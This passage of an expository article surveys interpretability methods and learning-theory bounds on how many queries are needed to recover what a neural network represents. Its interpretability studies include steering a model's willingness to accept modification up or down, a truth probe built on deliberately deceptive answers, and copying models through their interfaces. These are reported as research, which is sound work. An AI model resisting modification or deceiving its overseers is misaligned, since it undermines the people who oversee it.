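# Active versus passive querying in recovering what a trained model represents

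## What is being recovered, and four ways to query a model

A neural network is a numerical function with a very large number of parameters, which training sets by fitting the function to data. Nobody designs the steps that take the network from a question to an answer, so its developers can print every parameter and intermediate number and still not know how those steps work or what the intermediate numbers represent. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out.

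Researchers gather evidence about what a trained network represents in two broad ways. In passive querying, they run the network on ordinary data, such as text from the web, and record what happens inside it. In active querying, they pick or write particular inputs, or overwrite some of the network's internal numbers partway through a run and see how the output changes. A well-chosen experiment may settle in a few trials what observation would settle slowly or never. But it can also put the network in a state it never normally reaches, where its behavior may have little to do with how it normally works. A method can need few queries and still give wrong answers about the network in ordinary use, or need many and give correct ones.

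### The network and the standard tools

Most recent work concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Each layer of a language model computes a new vector at every position in the text, using the vectors from the layer before. An *activation* is the vector at a given layer and position for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which is where researchers most often measure activations. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output, and it ends with a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

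The individual entries of an activation (neurons) are hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers usually look for directions instead. A *feature* is a direction in activation space, or a subspace of a few dimensions, that researchers take to stand for one property, such as "this text is in French". The further an activation extends along the direction, the more strongly the property is present. The hypothesis that networks encode concepts this way has good evidence for some concepts, but it is false as a claim about all concepts in all models. The philosopher Cameron Yetman points out in *Representation in large language models* (2025) that people use "feature" sometimes for the vector and sometimes for the property. The vector sense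 is the useful one for experiments, because researchers can measure, add or remove a vector.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. The researcher has to name the property in advance. They then collect inputs, label each one, record the activation $h$ at some layer, and fit weights $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. If the probe works on new inputs, the property is linearly decodable at that layer, and $w$ is a candidate feature.

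A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small two-layer network trained without labels. It turns $h$ into coefficients $f_i$, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. The vectors $d_i$ form a learned dictionary of features, usually with many more entries than $h$ has dimensions. Someone then has to work out what each entry represents, typically by looking at the inputs on which its coefficient is largest.

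*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but replaces one activation, such as a layer's output, with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the activation at that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names, and later layers use it. Repeating this for every layer shows where in the network the difference between the landmarks matters.

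In *steering*, the researcher adds a vector $v$ while the model writes, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the *mean difference*, the average activation with a property present minus the average with it absent. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Meta's Llama 2 Chat models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding a vector for corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept modification) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding a sycophancy vector had little effect, changing the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

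### Function, encoded properties, mechanism

Someone who asks what a network has learned may want to know its input-output function (which answer it gives to each input), which properties of the input its activations encode, or the mechanism, meaning the steps by which it uses those properties to produce its answer. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) compare the search for a mechanism to the work of a cognitive scientist, who can describe a mind by its observable behaviour or by its biochemistry, but usually wants the algorithm in between. A network's weights, which correspond to the biochemistry, are fully available but not intelligible.

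Knowing what function a model computes does not tell us how the model computes it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a tic-tac-toe program that predicts every next board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. Nobody would want to say that this program has a model of the game. But a program that tracked the board would give the same answers, so input-output testing on those sequences could not distinguish the two.

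Knowing which properties are encoded does not give the mechanism either. Suppose, as Li and colleagues do, that a layer's activation has two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, that $Z_1$ contains a perfect record of some property, and that everything downstream depends only on $Z_2$. A probe will find the property with full accuracy, and erasing it will change nothing. Their contrasting case is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The neuron's value tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at zero, negative text. (A later paper questioned how much the neuron contributes to prediction, with results that Li and colleagues consider unclear.)

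"The model represents X" can mean that X is decodable from the activations, or that the model also uses X. Much confusion in the literature comes from presenting evidence for the weaker claim under a headline that suggests the stronger one. Yetman draws on philosophy of cognitive science to argue for a strong reading. He holds that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient but doesn't commit himself on whether they are necessary. His example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about which ink the printing factory had in stock. A person who navigates with the map uses only the information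 about the streets, so the map does not represent the ink.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds the criterion that it should be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, a network might judge whether two faces show the same expression. If the internal state that normally goes with "same" appears when the faces differ, and the network then outputs the wrong label, the error is evidence that the state represented sameness. Ordinary data may contain few such errors, but a researcher can produce them by overwriting the state.

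Real models also show a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that separates true from false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke its direction down into SAE features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's own True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for 16 that ranked high only on the probe's list and 1 percent for 16 random features. Part of the shortfall arose because the probe's ranking ignored how active each feature was on the test statements. When the researchers accounted for this, removing 16 features chosen from the probe flipped 17.6 percent. In this one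 model and task, the weights of an accurate probe were a poor guide to which features the model was using.

### Four kinds of query

Learning theory classifies queries by how much freedom the learner has in choosing them. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) sets out three levels for a learner trying to identify an unknown function. With *passive sampling*, the learner gets the function's value at points drawn at random from some distribution. With *pool selection*, the learner has a collection of random points and picks which ones to ask about. With a *synthesised input*, which theorists call a membership query, the learner may ask about any point, including points the distribution would never supply.

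For a trained network, the distribution is the *natural distribution*, meaning the inputs the model ordinarily receives and the activations they produce. Recording activations on random web pages is passive sampling. Searching a fixed body of text for the passages that most strongly activate a feature is pool selection. A prompt written about the Colosseum to test factual recall is a synthesised input, and so is an image that an optimiser adjusts pixel by pixel to maximise a neuron's activation.

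A network allows one more kind of query, which the classical theory has no place for because it treats the unknown function as a sealed box. This is *activation intervention*: overwrite or shift an internal activation and let the rest of the network run. It fits the scheme neatly if one regards everything after the chosen layer as a function in its own right, with the activation as its input. An intervention is then a membership query to that function. It allows more freedom than writing inputs does, because a researcher can install any state that some input would have produced, and also states that no input produces. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define intervention in just these terms, as setting a value that would not have arisen without the experimenter. (In Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, this is the step from seeing to doing.)

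### What "active" mixes together

The word "active" covers three ways to depart from passive sampling. An investigator may choose each query based on earlier answers, use inputs from outside the natural distribution, or intervene inside the network instead of at its input. Any of these can occur without the others.

Two textbook cases in Wang and Dughmi's paper show why adaptivity should be distinguished from the freedom to query points outside a pool. In the first, the unknown function is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to locate it to within $\varepsilon$. Random points take on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, because few of them land near the cut-off, while binary search takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is roughly a thousand labels against ten. Binary search also works on a large pool of natural points,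 so the whole gain comes from adaptivity. In the second case, the unknown is a straight line that divides a square in two. An adaptive learner confined to a pool needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels in the worst case, while one that can query any point needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the gain comes from leaving the pool.

Interpretability methods combine the ingredients in nearly every way:

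| Procedure | Adaptive? | Inputs | Acts inside the network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on random web text | No | Natural | No |
| Probe on written true/false statements | No | Constructed | No |
| Reading the passages that most excite a feature | No, one ranking | Natural, selected | No |
| Optimising an image to excite a neuron | Yes, at every step | Constructed | No |
| Removing a probe's direction while the model processes web text | No | Natural | Yes |
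| Patching every layer in turn between two written prompts | No | Constructed | Yes |
| Steering with a mean difference | Usually not | Constructed for the vector, any for the test | Yes |

In the fifth row, the experimenter uses a probe to find a decodable direction, deletes that direction, and measures how much the model's performance drops. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this design to Elazar and colleagues. The design is an intervention, even though every input can be natural.

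Patching is harder to classify because it combines values from real forward passes in ways that may not occur naturally. After the patch, one part of the network is in its Louvre state and the rest is in its Colosseum state, which a single prompt may never produce together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this in two dimensions. If the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of the point at its right-hand edge with the second coordinate of the point at its top gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Whether this does any harm depends on how the later layers process such activations. How far a patched state is from natural ones also depends on how much the patch replaces. If the researcher copies over the entire residual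 stream at one layer, at every position, the rest of the run is identical to the Louvre run. Mismatches arise when the patch covers only a single position, component or direction.

The researcher constructs the two prompts as well as the intervention, so both are part of the query. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces only the difference between the prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates components that handle landmarks, while replacing the English prompt with its Italian translation locates components that handle language. Patching does not detect components that do the same work for both prompts.

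Steering has two stages, and people tend to notice only the second. Adding the vector is an intervention, but computing it is pure recording, usually on constructed text. According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), most methods learn the vector from a contrastive dataset, with examples that show the target behaviour and examples that don't. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and ran each one twice, once ending in the answer letter that matched the behaviour and once in the other letter, so that the two prompts differed by a single token. For a dataset $D$ of questions $p$ with matching answer $c_+$ and opposite answer $c_-$, their vector at layer $L$ is

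$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big],$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at the answer letter. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) follows a looser recipe for 53 personality traits: instruct the model to display a trait, instruct it not to, and subtract the average activations over the two sets of replies. In *AutoLexSteer* (2026) a language model generates the contrast itself. For "bank" against "treasury", both lists of clues include money and finance, and only one includes teller.

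The formula does not require constructed text; one could compute the same average from web pages sorted by hand. Conversely, a probe, usually classed as a passive method, often learns from text written for the purpose. The truth probe in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment was trained on short factual statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, along with their negations, with the model instructed to answer deceptively. Comparing a probe with a steering vector may therefore mean comparing two ways of summarising the same constructed data, in which case the result is little evidence about natural versus constructed inputs.

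### Two yardsticks, and the price of a query

*Sample efficiency* is how few queries a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. Wang and Dughmi formalize this as sample complexity, the smallest number $n$ of labelled queries with which the best available strategy gets its error below $\varepsilon$, except with some small probability $\delta$, whatever the target function and distribution. The error is the probability, under the natural distribution, that the learned function and the true one disagree. So even a learner who invents every query is tested on natural data, and also needs some natural samples or prior knowledge of the distribution, because otherwise all the natural inputs might lie in a region it never queried.

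That definition covers only the input-output function. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an account matches the computation the model performs on natural inputs, so it also applies to claims about mechanism. Usage of the term varies. Mueller and colleagues describe it as fidelity to the original model, and use a separate term, counterfactual faithfulness, for whether interventions change the model's behaviour as a hypothesis predicts. An account can pass the counterfactual test on a set of patched states and still misdescribe what the model does without intervention.

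The effort needed to answer a query depends on who supplies the answer. In the usual setting for active learning, inputs are plentiful but labels are hard to get, because a person or a laboratory has to provide each one. In *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, Sharma (2026) counts labels separately from the unlabelled examples the learner looks through, and proves that using fewer labels can require looking through a very large number of unlabelled examples. Labels take little effort to get from a trained network, because anyone who can run the model can get its output and all its activations on any input with one forward pass.

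Interventions can require many forward passes. Tiwari and colleagues' SAE had 16,384 features and their evaluation set had 1,600 statements, so removing each feature separately on each statement would have taken about 26 million passes. They instead ranked features by gradient and removed them in groups. Such gradient shortcuts are common and, according to Sharkey and colleagues, work well in practice, though they only approximate the effect of a real intervention. Some other methods need less compute. For example, Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in under five minutes on a single graphics processor.

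Querying a model also takes the interpreter's time. Somebody, or another model, has to read the passages that most activate a feature, propose a meaning and check it. Sharkey and colleagues blame the field's weak record of validation partly on the time and mental labour this takes. A method that requires little reading can still require a lot of computation. To show a reader the ten passages that most activate a feature, a researcher may have to run the model on a million. The researcher may also need to know whether each input has the property in question, which the model does not supply. A probe for truth, for example, needs someone to know which statements are true. Researchers who write the statements themselves already have these labels, which is one practical reason why so much nominally passive work uses constructed text.

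## Proofs about how many queries are needed

Learning theorists have worked out query counts for problems much simpler than a language model. The simplest is the previous section's search for a cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose natural inputs are spread evenly over that range and the learner wants to locate the cut-off to within $\varepsilon = 0.001$. A random input has a one in a thousand chance of landing within 0.001 above the cut-off. After 1,000 labeled random inputs, there is still a 37 percent chance that none has landed there, and getting that chance down to 5 percent takes about 3,000. Binary search queries the midpoint of the remaining range and halves it with each answer, so ten queries shrink it to $2^{-10}$, just under 0.001.

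The gap also appears in how much information each answer gives. A yes/no answer gives one bit if the learner considered both answers equally likely, and less otherwise. Querying the midpoint always gives a full bit. Freund, Seung and colleagues point out in *Information, prediction, and query by committee* that random points increasingly fall where the learner already knows the answer, so the average information they give drops towards zero. No scheme does much better than binary search. Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) show in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* that a deterministic learner needs at least $\log_2 N(\varepsilon)$ questions, even if it can ask any yes/no question and knows the natural distribution. Here $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of guesses needed to have one within $\varepsilon$ of every possible target. For the cut-off, about 500 evenly spaced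 guesses are enough, so the learner needs about $\log_2 500 \approx 9$ questions.

Getting a full bit from every query doesn't guarantee low error, though. In Freund and colleagues' counterexample, there are two hidden cut-offs, and each natural input tests one or the other at random. A learner that keeps bisecting the first cut-off gets one bit per answer but learns nothing about the second, so its error never falls below a constant. In their remedy, the learner draws a natural input, picks at random two hypotheses that fit all the labels so far, and asks for the input's label only if the two hypotheses predict different labels. They prove that for this problem, and for a broad family of smooth decision rules, the error then falls exponentially with the number of labels.

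### Straight lines and intervals

Choosing from a pool of natural points works as well as inventing inputs when the goal is to find a cut-off, but not when it is to find a straight line dividing a square. Wang and Dughmi show why with points on a convex curve.

If $n$ points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. This gives $n$ candidate lines, each of which labels one point positive and the others negative. A learner that can query only those points will usually get the answer "negative", which rules out just one candidate, so in the worst case it has to query nearly all of them. If the natural inputs are spread evenly over the $n$ points, missing the positive one gives an error of $1/n$, so getting the error below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without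 Synthetic Data*, credit the argument to Sanjoy Dasgupta (2004) and add that it holds even if the learner knows the line's direction to within an arbitrarily narrow range.

Now suppose the learner asks about a point far outside the circle, due north of it. Straight lines extend indefinitely, so nearly every candidate that slices off a point on the northern half of the circle also has this distant point on its positive side. One answer therefore removes about half of the candidates. A second query, in a direction that splits the remaining arc, removes half of what is left. With 1,000 points, about ten of these queries can replace nearly a thousand queries about points on the circle.

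That argument handles one special list of candidates, but Wang and Dughmi prove the logarithmic count for arbitrary lines and arbitrary natural distributions. The learner first collects on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ unlabelled natural points, enough that any two lines that agree on all of them disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of natural inputs. It then finds a centrepoint of this sample, a point for which every half-plane containing it also contains at least a third of the sample. Next it queries the four corners of a square drawn around the sample and centred on that point. If three corners share a label, everything in the triangle between them has that label too, which determines the labels of a third of the sample. Otherwise the learner queries the centre and the midpoints of two edges. Each round uses at most seven queries and determines the labels of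 at least a twelfth of the remaining points, and the learner repeats the procedure on the rest.

The constants in this proof are loose. With one unspecified constant set to 1, the proof guarantees an error of at most one in a thousand after about 800 queries, not much fewer than 1,000, and at most one in a million after about 1,400. When the natural inputs lie evenly over the square, a much simpler scheme works. It queries the corners, then runs a binary search along each of the two edges whose ends give different outputs. This takes about 24 queries to reach an error of one in a thousand.

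The advantage also holds for *halfspaces* (everything on one side of a flat boundary) in any number of dimensions $d$. Max Hopkins and colleagues proved in *Point Location and Active Learning* (2020) that close to $d \log n$ synthesised queries are enough to label all $n$ points of any finite set.

*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) finds much the same gap when the natural inputs follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, which may seem less contrived than points on a circle. Leaving aside smaller factors, selecting from a pool of $m$ points takes about $d/(\varepsilon \log m)$ labels, so the pool has to be exponentially large before selection helps much. This is because random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another, so when one side of the boundary is rare, finding one example of it helps the learner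 very little in finding the next. A learner that can synthesise inputs only has to search for a rare example once, and then needs a number of queries roughly proportional to $d$.

Prior knowledge can partly replace free queries. Black and colleagues suppose that the learner has a list of $D$ directions and knows that the boundary is perpendicular to one of them. The obvious method runs a separate binary search along each direction, which takes about $D \log n$ labels for a pool of $n$ points. Their method runs the searches in parallel and needs on the order of $D + \log n$ labels, all for points in the pool. With 100 directions and a million points, their method needs on the order of 120 labels, the obvious method needs about 2,000, and a learner with no list may need a million.

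For intervals, neither kind of freedom helps. The target is positive between two unknown ends $a$ and $b$ and negative elsewhere. Take $n$ evenly spaced points, and suppose the interval is so short that it contains exactly one of them. Querying a point in the pool rules out one candidate, as on the circle. Querying between the points rules out nothing, since every candidate gives "negative" there. In the circle example, a single distant query could test hundreds of candidate lines together because they overlapped outside the circle. The short intervals don't overlap, so the learner has to test them one at a time.

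If the learner knows that the interval is at least $w$ wide, the search for a positive example takes on the order of $1/w$ queries, and binary search then finds both ends. A learner that already has a positive example can skip the first search.

### The star number and the halving dimension

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) turned the circle argument into a general test for pool selection. The *star number* is the largest $s$ for which there are points $x_1, \dots, x_s$, a base hypothesis $h_0$ and rivals $h_1, \dots, h_s$ such that each rival $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ at $x_i$ and at none of the other points. If $h_0$ is true, a learner choosing among those points has to check all $s$ of them to exclude every rival.

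For cut-offs on a line, the star number is 2. Among any three points, at least two lie on the same side of the base cut-off, and moving the cut-off far enough to flip the farther one also flips the nearer one. The star number is infinite for intervals and for lines in the plane.

Write $\Lambda$ for the number of labels that the best pool learner needs against the worst target and natural distribution. Hanneke and Yang prove that for an infinite class of hypotheses without noise, up to constant factors,

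$$\max\left\{\min\left(s, \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),\, d,\, \log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right\} \;\lesssim\; \Lambda \;\lesssim\; \min\left\{s,\, \tfrac{d}{\varepsilon},\, \tfrac{sd}{\log s}\right\}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ now stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If $s$ is finite, the count grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If $s$ is infinite, it grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon$. Nothing lies in between.

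| Target | Star number | Labels with pool selection | Labels with synthesised inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off on a line | 2 | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Straight line in the plane | infinite | order $1/\varepsilon$ | order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Interval | infinite | order $1/\varepsilon$ | order $1/\varepsilon$ |
| Interval at least $w$ wide | about $2/w$ | order $1/w + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $1/w + \log(1/\varepsilon)$ |

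The second and third rows have the same star number but different counts in the last column, so the star number cannot be the right test for synthesised inputs. Nobody has yet proved what the right test is. The first alternative Wang and Dughmi try also fails. It counts the inputs, chosen from anywhere, that a teacher who knows the target would need to identify it. They build a class in which two inputs are always enough for the teacher, but a learner who doesn't know the target still has to search for it.

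Their proposed replacement is the *synthesised halving dimension*. For any finite set of $m$ points and any collection of hypotheses not yet ruled out, this is the number of inputs the learner must choose in advance to guarantee that the answers eliminate at least half of the remaining ways to label those points. If this number stays bounded as $m$ grows, the learner can keep halving, and on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries suffice. Wang and Dughmi prove this and conjecture the converse, that every class learnable with so few queries has a bounded halving dimension.

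They prove a bound for near-perfect learners. If $\log_2 m + B$ queries always identify the labels of $m$ points, for some fixed $B$, then the halving dimension is at most $2^{B+2} - 1$. But a learner might start slowly and catch up. In one of their examples, the target is one of 1,024 compartments in one of ten boxes. Ten queries find the box and ten more find the binary digits of the compartment, so 20 queries identify the target among 10,240 candidates. But a query about the digits gets a "no" unless it concerns the right box, so the learner can need at least five queries to eliminate half of the candidates, and this delay grows with the number of boxes. Each class built this way is finite, and merging them all into one infinite class makes the target slow to identify, so the example does not refute the conjecture.

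### Why free queries still require natural data

In Wang and Dughmi's proof for straight lines, the learner uses the unlabelled natural points to find out which errors matter. The choice between two lines makes no difference if they disagree only where there are no natural inputs, even if that area is large, but it does matter if they disagree over a sliver that contains half of the natural inputs.

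Kulkarni and colleagues show that without random draws from the natural distribution, a learner can learn a class of hypotheses only if the class is finite, even if it can ask any yes/no question, including questions about that distribution. It therefore cannot learn a cut-off on a line, which a passive learner learns easily. For any infinite class, they construct an infinite list of possible worlds, each with its own target and natural distribution. In each new world, the natural inputs are split equally between two points, and every earlier target in the list is wrong about exactly one of them. Any yes/no question divides the list into two parts, at least one of which is infinite. If an adversary always gives the answer that keeps an infinite part, then after any number of questions the learner still has infinitely many worlds to choose from, and a bad choice gives it a 50 percent error.

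Adding freely chosen queries to random draws doesn't reduce the number of draws needed either. Eisenberg and Rivest (1990), in *On the Sample Complexity of PAC-Learning Using Random and Chosen Examples*, prove that for cut-offs, rectangles and halfspaces, a learner that uses both still needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\delta)$ examples, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. Eisenberg (1992), in *On the Sample Complexity of Pac-learning using Random and Chosen Examples*, gives the full proof. These classes always contain another candidate so close to the true target that the learner will almost certainly never query a point where the two differ. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the natural probability is moved onto one such point, $m$ random draws all miss it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and a learner that has never seen the point cannot tell which label is right.

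This fits with the logarithmic counts above, because Eisenberg and Rivest count every example, while Wang and Dughmi count only labels. Finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes roughly 7,000 unlabelled natural points and 13 labels. For a question about a language model's outputs, this saves computation, because the researcher needs a large body of text but has to run the model on very little of it. The saving disappears if the question is about what a later layer does with its activations, because the natural inputs are then activations, and collecting 7,000 of them requires running the model.

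Eisenberg and Rivest also found an exception for smooth natural distributions, in which no region's probability exceeds some fixed multiple of its volume. In that case, free queries reduce the total number of examples needed to learn a cut-off to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Smoothness rules out hiding probability on a single point. Natural text is far from smooth, since almost every possible string of characters is gibberish that nobody will ever type.

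### Confused labellers and networks that always answer

Free queries once failed in practice for a different reason. In 1992, Eric Baum and Lang tried Baum's membership-query algorithm for learning neural networks on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), the algorithm typically generated a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. Baum and Lang had not had this problem in earlier experiments because a second neural network supplied the labels.

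Interpretability researchers work under the same conditions as those earlier experiments. A network returns an output for any input, however strange, and returns the same output every time unless the researcher adds randomness. For this reason, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, consider query synthesis better suited to automated labellers than to human ones. They study how an outsider could copy a model through its public interface, and they argue that error on natural inputs is the wrong measure once the queries no longer come from the natural distribution. For halfspaces, they instead measure how far the learned boundary's direction is from the true one. That measure suits someone who wants to copy the model, but a researcher who wants to know how the model handles ordinary text still cares about error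 on ordinary text. Strange inputs are useful to that researcher only if they reveal something about how the model handles ordinary text.

Whether answers to queries far from the data are informative about natural inputs depends on the hypothesis class. In the circle example, the query far to the north was informative because the boundary was a straight line, so locating it there also located it near the data. If the boundary bends somewhere beyond the circle, the network's answer to the distant query is correct but gives no information about the natural inputs. Lang and Baum could at least tell that something was wrong because the answers they received were inconsistent, but a network's answers give no such sign.

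Diakonikolas and colleagues give a mathematical version of this worry. If one side of a halfspace is rare under a Gaussian distribution and the labels have no noise, a learner can quickly find examples of that side by querying points extremely far from the origin. In high dimensions, though, nearly all of the natural data lie close to a sphere of radius about $\sqrt{d}$. An exponentially small amount of label noise, far too little to notice on natural data, can make every answer away from that sphere worthless. Something similar could easily be true of trained networks, because training leaves their behaviour largely unconstrained away from the data they see.

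### Assumptions that a trained network breaks

Except in the Gaussian case, the logarithmic counts above all assume that the learner knows the class of possible targets, that this class contains the true target, and that every label is correct. Freund and colleagues call the last two together their main unrealistic assumption.

Random errors are the easiest to handle. Hanneke and Yang show that if each label is wrong with probability at most $\beta$, where $\beta$ is below one half, the number of queries for classes with a finite star number stays roughly logarithmic but is multiplied by about $1/(1-2\beta)^2$. When 40 percent of labels are wrong, that factor is 25. Similarly, *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (2025) describes a learner that keeps the benefit of binary search by repeating each query enough times to average out the noise. The benefit shrinks when many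 inputs have labels close to a coin toss. In the noisiest cases of this kind that Hanneke and Yang study, the number of queries grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ for every class, including cut-offs. Active learners still need fewer labels than passive ones in these cases, but not exponentially fewer.

In interpretability, the more likely problem is that the hypothesis is slightly wrong. If a researcher assumes that a model's answer depends on which side of a flat boundary an activation falls, and the real boundary has some dents, the model will depart from the hypothesis at the same places on every run. Angluin and colleagues call errors of this kind persistent, and repeating the query does not remove them. They find efficient algorithms for certain logical formulas with a limited number of exceptions. But these algorithms also need a second kind of query, in which the learner proposes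 a complete hypothesis and receives a counterexample if it is wrong, and no one can answer such queries for a language model.

The class is usually unknown too. Nobody can write down a manageable list of the functions that a language model might be computing, and any class broad enough to include short intervals needs at least as many queries as they do, on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. But the researcher gets more from each query than the theorems allow, because a forward pass returns thousands of numbers rather than a single yes or no. Wang and Dughmi leave richer answers to future work, and the next section's proofs about copying whole networks depend on them.

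Some narrow questions about a network come close to meeting the assumptions. Finding the strength at which a steering vector flips an answer from "yes" to "no" is a cut-off problem if the answer flips only once. Finding the one component out of 1,000 that a behaviour depends on takes up to 999 interventions if the researcher disables components one at a time, but about ten if they disable half of the remaining candidates at each step. Disabling half the candidates at once is a synthesised query, much like the distant point north of the circle, and can fail in the same way. If two components in different halves can each produce the behaviour alone, disabling either half changes nothing, and the researcher concludes that neither half matters.

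## Recovering automata and whole networks from chosen inputs

A cut-off has one unknown number and a straight line in the plane has two. A trained network has far more, but algorithms can also recover some larger targets completely from chosen inputs. The classic one is L*, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, which recovers finite automata.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, moves to a state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. Its language is the set of strings it accepts. In L*, the learner uses membership queries to ask whether a particular string is in the language. It also uses *equivalence queries*, in which it proposes a complete automaton and receives a *counterexample* (a string that the proposed automaton classifies wrongly) if there is one.

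Suppose the language consists of all strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Its smallest automaton has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but the learner isn't given this automaton. The learner fills in an *observation table*, whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings to append to them. At first the only ending is the empty string, ε, so each cell records whether its row's string is in the language.

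| Row | In the language? |
| --- | --- |
| ε | no |
| 0 | no |
| 1 | yes |
| 10 | yes |
| 11 | no |

The learner starts with ε as its only known state and asks about ε and its one-symbol extensions, 0 and 1. Two strings that lead to the same state must get the same answers whatever follows them. The answer for 1 differs from the answer for ε, so 1 leads to a second state, and the learner asks about its extensions, 10 and 11. Since 0 and 11 get the same answer as ε, and 10 gets the same answer as 1, every extension now matches a known state. The learner proposes an automaton in which 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 switches it. This automaton is correct, and the learner has found it with five membership queries and one equivalence query.

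A two-state language never requires a counterexample, because one state accepts, the other rejects, and a single symbol leads from one to the other. The language of strings with at least two 1s needs three states. The answers for ε, 0 and 1 are all "no", so the learner first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. It receives a counterexample, say 11, and adds its ending, 1, as a new column. The rows for ε and 1 now differ, because appending 1 to them gives 1, which is not in the language, and 11, which is. The row for 11 differs from both, which gives the third state, and the next proposal is correct.

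L*'s computing time grows only polynomially with the number of states, but a learner working from a fixed list of labelled strings may need much more time. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) contrasts L* with E. Mark Gold's 1978 result that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given list is NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every list unless P = NP. Even a long list can omit the strings that would separate two states, and the learner then has to search through the possible ways of merging states. L* can obtain the separating strings through its queries, so it doesn't have to solve the NP-hard problem.

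### Extracting automata from trained networks

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a trained network exactly, and membership queries alone cannot show that a hypothesis matches the network, since infinitely many languages fit any finite set of answers. One substitute is random testing, which goes back to Angluin's early work. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares it with true equivalence queries. Random testing will probably miss an error that occurs only on very rare strings.

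In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) present a better substitute for L*'s equivalence query when the target is a recurrent network, which reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state vector after each. They divide the space of state vectors into regions, treat each region as a state of a second, cruder automaton, and explore this automaton in parallel with the one L* proposes. When the two conflict, they run the network on the strings in question. If L*'s automaton is wrong about one of them, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise a region is too coarse, and they split it. L* itself uses only inputs and outputs, but recorded activations help choose which inputs to try. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches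 the network.

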